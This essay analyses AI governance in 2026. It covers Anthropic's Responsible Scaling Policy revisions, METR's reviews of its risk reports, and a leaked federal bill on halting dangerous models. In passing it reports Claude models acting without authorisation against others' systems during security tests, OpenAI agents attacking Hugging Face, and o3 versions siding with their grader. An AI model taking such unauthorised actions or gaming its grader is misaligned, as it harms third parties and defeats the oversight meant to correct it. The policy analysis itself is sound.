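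*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explained why comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, and smaller pieces are easier to guess, so their loss per token is lower. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

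Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He then gave three reasons why loss makes a poor limit, which *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarises.

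His main objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores much lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

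Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which later versions sided more with their grader, give some independent support for this worry.

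These are good objections, and it would be unfair to treat them as proof of Zarkesh's theory. Zarkesh had already made the first one, writing that loss is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. In none of the three did Kaplan complain that the measure would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though he could have, and he didn't reject the idea of limits. He wants companies to track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for other measurements, so their positions are fairly close.

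The exchange also gives some unexpected support to Amodei's theory of a race to the top, though here OpenAI set the example. It published sensitive data, and Anthropic did the same within two weeks.

Zarkesh's concern applies more to what happens next. Kaplan's extra measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are harder to verify. Zarkesh doubts that shared tests of capability and alignment would work in practice, because it is getting harder to measure how models fail. METR spent eleven weeks estimating how much AI was speeding up research at one company, arrived at a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and could not publish most of its best evidence. If the companies based a limit on that kind of estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have to accept a judgement about the other that they could not check.

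## Whether Anthropic's safety commitments can be relied on

An agreement on limits would work only if each company kept its promise even after doing so became expensive. Anthropic has a longer record to judge than its rivals because it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before they had anything comparable. It has since revised the policy eight times, including five times in 2026.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

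Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment" not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy listed in advance the abilities Anthropic would treat as dangerous and the safeguards each one required, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

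For example, ASL-3 applied once a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic then needed filters that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and enough security to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

Two of the thresholds concerned AI research. Once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Once a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, the company would need at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-backed thieves.

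If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. It expected to need the harshest steps only rarely. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

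Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. It would then have to admit how large the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

Anthropic had already loosened some smaller promises. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that handle the weights. None of these decisions changed the pledge to stop. Anthropic announced all of them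 and reported the late evaluation itself.

### What version 3 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, according to its online change log (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It removed the threshold two weeks later.

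Removing that threshold probably changed little, though the timing looks bad. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, which is much of what crossing the threshold would have required. The new policy also added a category for models that might sabotage their developer's work.

Dropping the commitment to pause mattered much more. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the strictest safeguards in the second group and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It replaced the pause with two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these at the time as models that could fit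 two years of AI progress into one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic does not yet have | Either Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close; or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk |
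| What it must do | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is sufficient | Delay development and deployment as needed |
| When it may continue | The required safeguards are in place | When ahead: it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead. When competitors are careful: it matches their safety |
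| If the facts are unclear | Treat the model as dangerous | No duty to delay |
| If competitors are careless | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the government to act | No duty to delay; if it relies on the comparison to justify a high risk, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Anthropic's third promise is to try hard to match safeguards that a competitor has shown to be better and no more expensive, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

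The new conditions do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. They also reverse the burden of proof, because Anthropic used to need evidence of safety to continue and now has to stop only if it has evidence about its competitors. That evidence will often be missing, since companies keep their unreleased models and security arrangements secret. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

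Anthropic did add some duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work and publicly grade itself on them, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

### The reason for dropping the pause

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. In its view, if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

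This is the same argument Amodei makes against a general pause, and it has some force. But the old footnote already dealt with careless competitors, so Anthropic did not need to drop the pledge to respond to them. Anthropic also wrote in version 3 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." It therefore gave up the pledge before anyone had forced it to, including for cases the argument doesn't cover, such as when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are.

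The sharpest dispute was over whether Anthropic had broken its word. An insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer admitted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A critic replied in the comments that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. The critic thought Anthropic should have told people at the time that the policy was an internal document, published for transparency, and not a promise to them.

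The insider is right about the text, but the critic has the better case about what Anthropic led people to believe, since the company itself called the policy a public commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined the company or defended it in public because it had promised to stop has a fair complaint, even if a careful reader would have noticed the footnote.

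Still, if Anthropic's leaders no longer intended to pause alone, saying so in February was more honest than keeping the pledge and breaking it in a crisis. But if rivals and legislators copied the earlier, stronger version, some of them may copy the weaker one too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute that studies AI governance, notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

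### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic has a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that sabotage people's work or escape human control. The framework also covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents.

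Much of Anthropic's published framework under SB 53 overlaps with the RSP, but the RSP is voluntary. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed SB 53, developers can face fines under the law for breaking the commitments in their published frameworks. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP probably wouldn't lead to those fines.

This gives every developer a reason to put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and as little as possible in the other. Calvin more or less accused Anthropic of doing this by charging that the framework places no binding limits on the company's own use of its models.

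The charge is narrower than it sounds, because the framework does discuss sabotage and loss of control, which could both happen inside the company. SB 53 also requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company can assess and report a danger without being obliged to stop using the model.

The RSP isn't much stricter about internal models. If Anthropic determines that one could pose a significantly greater risk than the models it has already publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. Neither document therefore does much to restrict the use of Claude to build its successors, the use that most worries the critics.

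### The summer incidents and the letter to Congress

Publishing information about risks is useful only if Anthropic describes its failures accurately. The accuracy of its descriptions became an issue in the summer, after disclosures that Claude models had acted without authorisation on the live internet during cybersecurity tests.

In a letter to Congress, which Mowshowitz quotes from Calvin's list, Anthropic said that a "misconfiguration" was the best explanation for the incidents and that they did not show Claude had misaligned goals. The company later walked back that claim.

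The two explanations in the letter can both be true. A badly configured test can explain how a model reached somebody else's computers, but not why it acted against them. The reason could be innocent, for instance if the model mistook real systems for part of the exercise. But legislators needed to know whether the cause lay in the test or in the model, and Anthropic gave them the more comfortable answer with too much confidence. If the summer's incidents were among those that Kaplan later linked to faulty training environments, part of the cause was what the models had learned.

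Anthropic did more than its written commitments required. Over the summer it paused training for several weeks and moved staff to security work. Version 3 contained no general duty to pause after an incident, although in April the company had added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

The summer pause is probably the best evidence for Amodei's view that flexibility does not have to mean laxity. Anthropic was moving fast, and it gave up some weeks of work without having promised anyone that it would. The pause is weaker evidence about what the company would do in the situation the old pledge covered, where a successful new model turns out to be more capable than its safeguards allow. A company has good commercial reasons to fix its security after an embarrassing failure, but it would have far fewer to stop work on a successful model.

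### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Version 3 partly replaces fixed rules with Risk Reports and outside reviewers. Anthropic has to get an external review only in some circumstances, but it has asked METR to review parts of both reports so far.

In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high.

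The second report appeared on 14 August and ran to 186 pages. A blog post on its cybersecurity content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarizes the main changes. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but less confidently, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure further improvement.

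A safety commitment can fail without anyone deciding to break it. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Maintaining those filters is one of the few safeguards that Anthropic still promises whatever its competitors do, and Amodei cites the strictness of its biology filters as a sacrifice the company makes for safety.

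In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it could have kept to itself, and wrote that he had therefore been wrong to be sceptical of its reports. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but wouldn't have expected Anthropic to tell people about all of them. He added that this judgement assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst.

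METR's staff published their first review of the August report on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement depends heavily on whether the company described its evidence fairly. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. Still, a review offers much less protection if the company can suppress it, even if the company never does.

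METR had far more access for its second review, which it carried out alongside its study of how fast Anthropic was speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

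The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

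Anthropic's public sentence was literally true, since its best estimate was below two. But the measurements were too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, the threshold at which the policy imposed new duties. The public version gave readers a fairly firm "no" to a question that the company was privately answering with "maybe". Readers learned this about three months later, and only because Anthropic had let METR see the private version and publish its findings.

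### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The threshold METR had in mind is the most important one left in the policy, because it is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has had trouble defining it. In February the company said a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

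The current definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. There are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which three things have to be true:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is whichever is faster, the pace it would expect without much help from AI or the best such pace it has seen over at least three generations of models.
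- The automation of research could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A company that doubled the rate would make two such years' progress in one, improving its models 81-fold (9 × 9).

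Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not apply if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because something else was slowing it down. It reasoned that progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The change is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to cross, and it came a week before the date that the August report covered. A suspicious reader could say that the company raised the threshold as its models approached it. METR thought the July models might have crossed it even after the change.

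On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The definition allows this, because expecting a doubling is enough. The timing suggests METR's review may have influenced the announcement, though the company was also about to sell shares and had legal reasons to be careful about what it told investors.

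### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The clearest new duty is external review. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. It will ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

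Even this duty may not apply yet. It covers reports on models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic says it met the threshold because of models it expects to build, so it could argue that a report on its current models needs no outside review. The trust can still request a review itself, a power Anthropic gave it in April.

The policy also lists Anthropic's plans for models at this level. The company will fund ambitious research on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. It will keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will regularly assess how well aligned Claude is, and build an internal team that is better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do the same.

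Anthropic would have to delay its work only if it had clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that every competitor has the risks contained. The first would be hard to claim, since OpenAI's models have also been improving much faster this year. The second would be just as hard to claim after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Neither condition seems to apply, so the training delay Anthropic announced on 30 November was probably voluntary.

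The old policy would have been much more demanding. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for any model that crossed a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would have had to wait for security that could resist state-sponsored thieves before training or deploying such a model, or else publicly invoke the footnote and explain to the US government why it was continuing. The closest requirement in version 3.4 is one of the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. So the February rewrite changed Anthropic's obligations, and the change mattered within nine months.

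### Which promises have lasted

Anthropic has mostly kept its disclosure promises. It has published its Risk Reports roughly on schedule, logged changes to the policy, and sought outside reviews before it had to. By April it had also met two of its first roadmap goals, although one was only to launch some security projects and the other to complete an internal report. It promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns, and Coxon and Zarkesh have both criticised it freely.

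Other promises have changed, some for the better. The trust can now demand reviews and approve reviewers. But Anthropic used to promise complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July it has promised them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but employees who can compare the private report with the public one are an important check on what Anthropic tells everyone else.

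Anthropic has dropped the promises that would have forced it to act. It no longer promises to pause on its own, to withdraw a model or delete its weights when safeguards fall short, or to have ASL-4 security before it builds a model that dramatically accelerates research. It has also dropped a promise to notify the US government when a model needs stronger protection than the basic level. The MisAnthropic Statement is therefore right that Anthropic weakened its pledges.

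On this record, people can reasonably expect Anthropic to tell them about a serious danger, though perhaps some months late and in milder words than it uses internally. They have much less reason to count on it to stop. It paused in the summer and may do so again, but the decision now rests almost entirely with its executives.

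## The leaked federal bill

A law could take the decision to stop away from the executives. Amodei has asked for binding regulation since June, so the bill Anthropic sent to Congress shows how much outside control the company was prepared to propose. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

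The draft was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section, three possible titles and blanks for some of the penalties. But the main provisions were complete enough for lawyers and campaigners to work out what the bill would do.

### Which companies it covered

The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who had trained such a model, or started to, was a frontier developer. Frontier developers above a $500 million revenue threshold would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. The Department of Commerce would enforce these requirements.

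That is fairly broad coverage, since California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, ten times as many. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill critics most often compare with Anthropic's draft, also starts at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it in July. The bill requires continuing outside assessment only of developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Its regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better methods keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs.

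Anthropic's draft was therefore the stronger of the two on coverage. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) also praises its rules on company security and thinks its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research improve on FRONTIER. He objects to how the draft deals with a dangerous model once somebody finds one.

### A dangerous model under Anthropic's draft

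Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model's filters are easy to get around.

The developer would choose and pay the evaluator, although the payment could not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. A developer that expected problems could hire a lenient evaluator and might release its model without anyone reporting them.

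A rigorous evaluator would still have to decide whether the danger met the bill's test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls. The bill covers the kind of danger this model poses, and the harm would probably be large enough. But the evaluator might expect an attack within a few years without being able to call it imminent, in which case the developer could go ahead.

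An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under that wording, one that noticed the risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

Commerce could not block the model on its own authority. It would have to petition a federal court in Washington and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. That would be hard for a department with few AI experts, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Officials might decide the case was too weak, or prefer not to bring it. Even if they did bring it, the developer could release the model while they were still preparing the case.

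The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin complained that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This is slightly unfair, because the court could not act without finding an imminent risk of mass harm. Still, a developer with millions of customers could argue at length about the harm of an interruption, and a judge with no technical training might well resolve any doubts in the developer's favor.

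If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. By then, people might have been using it for weeks.

### The same model under the FRONTIER Act

FRONTIER has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Developers would hire their own evaluators under this bill too, but the evaluators would need a federal licence. To get one, they would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and used adequate methods. They could lose it if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe.

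The evaluator would have to refer the biological weapon case to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of determining that the danger was imminent. FRONTIER defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, so an evaluator who expected an attack within a few years could probably still refer the model.

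The Secretary could then order the developer to stop, based on a preliminary judgement and without going to court. If the danger was too pressing to give notice, the Secretary could issue the order first and give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards. The order would take effect on delivery and could cover development and internal use as well as release. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

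This provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. After that, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it based on new findings. Courts could not intervene before the final order, except on constitutional claims. They could then overturn that order only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

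The developer could still release the model under FRONTIER, because evaluators can't veto a release and the Secretary may issue an order but doesn't have to. If the Secretary were friendly with the developer, or unconvinced, no other federal official could step in, because the bill makes these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

A Secretary hostile to a company could also misuse the power to take its main product off the market for weeks before any judge examined the evidence. After its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic had more reason than most companies to fear this.

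### The law as it stood

In October 2026 no federal statute provided a procedure for stopping a dangerous model, so a developer could legally release one unless somebody found other grounds to block it. The Trump administration had already done so by placing Anthropic's newest models under export controls, and the company took them offline for everyone. Mowshowitz treats this as proof that the government could already take a model down before arguing its case, though he calls the method terrible and ad hoc and says it damaged America's relations with its allies.

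State laws were less directly helpful. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly set disclosure and reporting requirements for developers. But state courts have general powers to order companies to stop harmful conduct, and a state could pass a stricter law.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Law as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | A registered evaluator, who can self-certify | A licensed evaluator, for the very largest developers | Depends on the state and the developer |
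| Who can block it | A federal court, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce | Nobody under a dedicated federal law; officials have used export controls |
| When a block can begin | After Commerce persuades a judge | As soon as the Secretary serves an order | Depends on the power used |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at first | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Depends on the power used |
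| Whether states can suspend a model for catastrophic risk | No | The bill does not expressly forbid it | Possibly, through the courts or new laws |

Critics argued that Anthropic's draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it would be with no federal bill. The draft would create one difficult way to block a model and close several uncertain ones. Stanciuc reported that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Hashim added that it was written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably become even harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

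This argument is convincing about the states but less certain about the federal government, because Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the administration could still have done what it did to Anthropic's models. But a ban on suspensions by other officials would at least give a developer an argument to make in court.

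### The state laws it would have overridden

Many members of Congress want preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject, in return for regulating AI at all. Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on developers for incident reporting, outside evaluation and public disclosure about safety. States would have kept their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and how businesses use AI.

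This would have displaced the main provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Illinois had gone furthest by requiring independent audits, which IAPP identified as the law's distinguishing feature. Anthropic was offering to give up state protections it had backed in California and Illinois in exchange for a federal law that was weaker in some respects than a bill already before Congress.

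FRONTIER would preempt much the same three subjects, so its supporters can't object to the general idea. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier version from June would have restricted state laws specifically about developing AI models, but only for three years. FRONTIER's preemption covers narrower subjects and has no end date. FRONTIER does let state attorneys general sue developers for breaking the federal rules, which leaves states some part in enforcement.

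The bigger difference is in what the federal government could do after taking over from the states. FRONTIER's regulator would write minimum requirements for company safety frameworks and review them every year. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what made a model safe enough. If the law proved too weak, Congress would have to pass another one. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation concerned with AI auditing, said that a law preempting state rules should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time."

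That seems right, particularly for Anthropic. Its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. A company that expects the technology to change that fast has little reason to want rules that only Congress can update, unless it worries more about what a regulator would do with the power to change them.

### What the critics thought it revealed

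Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concerns. He saw the draft as the work of a company that wanted to protect itself after the executive branch had treated it capriciously. He quotes a sharper version from Mowshowitz, who said Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

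Anthropic had decent reasons to be cautious. Officials had shut down its models once without a clear procedure, and could use a new power for political revenge. To guard against this, FRONTIER requires written reasons, time limits, a hearing and eventual court review. Anthropic could have asked for an earlier hearing before a judge while still letting Commerce act first. Under its draft, the public would remain exposed to the model until the court ruled.

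The timing made Hashim angrier. FRONTIER's sponsors had developed their bill before the public knew about most of the summer's rogue AI incidents. By October, several of those incidents and Coxon's resignation had made strong regulation politically easier, and Hashim feared that passing a weak federal law would use up the opportunity. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but noted that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point, and that legislators usually compromise downwards from there.

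He also thought the risk thresholds were outdated. Anthropic had taken the figures from California law, which uses them mainly to decide what developers must disclose and report. They are much harder to meet as a condition for stopping a model. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, did so little damage that Commerce would have struggled to show an imminent billion-dollar risk. FRONTIER uses the same figures, so it would be unfair to raise this objection only against Anthropic.

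Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, also publicly criticised the draft, which would have overridden much of his law. He had already argued with Anthropic about when states should regulate.

### The earlier disputes over SB 1047 and RAISE

The older of the two disputes was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Anthropic asked legislators to focus on deterrence by holding companies responsible for catastrophes that occurred, instead of enforcing safety measures before any harm. It argued that best practices for prevention were still developing. Legislators removed several provisions, but the governor vetoed the bill.

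Making developers pay for the damage they cause gives them a reason to be careful in ways no legislator has thought of. But liability is a poor deterrent for the disasters Anthropic warns about, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to order payment. The 2026 draft kept state common law on liability, under which victims can sue, and added the power to block a model. That went further than Anthropic had wanted in 2024, but the power could be used only so close to actual harm that the draft kept some of the earlier approach.

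In June 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, Clark said the bill was too vague about what counted as a safety incident. He objected to its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and warned that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. He also said there would ideally be one rule for the whole country.

Bores answered that parts of this were misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and that courts would normally save the largest fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the first report could be short. Bores was more convincing about smaller companies, since few businesses that spend $100 million on a training run are small. Clark's complaint about vague definitions was more reasonable.

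Anthropic has fairly consistently preferred a single national rule. But under its June 2026 framework, Quartz reported, state rules would stay in force unless Congress matched or exceeded what Anthropic was proposing. The framework also called for "qualified" evaluators and for penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The October draft let evaluators attest to their own qualifications, so the spokesperson was wrong, or at least too generous, to say it represented the June proposals.

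### Anthropic's replies

By 19 October, three days after the leak, Anthropic had become less confident in the text. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that his team had shared a draft with a few congressional offices already working on the subject.

On preemption, he said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard." He compared this to the federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state regulation untouched. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong federal standard. Cimino conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity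 to shut down a model.

Those would be substantial changes. If California could require evaluators to be qualified, a developer working there would find it much harder to hire a lenient one. Rules on shutdown capacity would also help, but they would not give states the power to order a shutdown, and Cimino did not clearly promise them that power.

Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing it to emergency powers over workplace safety and dangerous chemicals. He said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever did. Mowshowitz objected that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, where officials can sensibly weigh costs against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He added that workplace safety law lets the government seek a temporary court order without first notifying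 the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a faster procedure than the one critics found in the draft.

Cimino said the thresholds did not excuse a company from liability or limit the government's other tools, and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

Amodei gave a similar account in December, when he admitted he had never read the draft, and the blanks in the text support both men's accounts. But the draft was finished enough for a spokesperson to recommend its policies to Congress on the day it leaked, so Anthropic's staff apparently saw nothing badly wrong with it until outsiders objected. If the chief executive had not read it either, the company needs better internal checks on what its lobbyists circulate.

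### What has changed since October

In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation that go further than the draft. He proposes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which Cimino had said were too new to put into the bill. The limits would restrict companies before anyone was hurt, whereas liability mostly works afterwards and the draft's blocking power applied only when disaster was imminent. They would also need a regulator able to measure progress and change the rules as models improved, but the draft gave Commerce no power to set standards.

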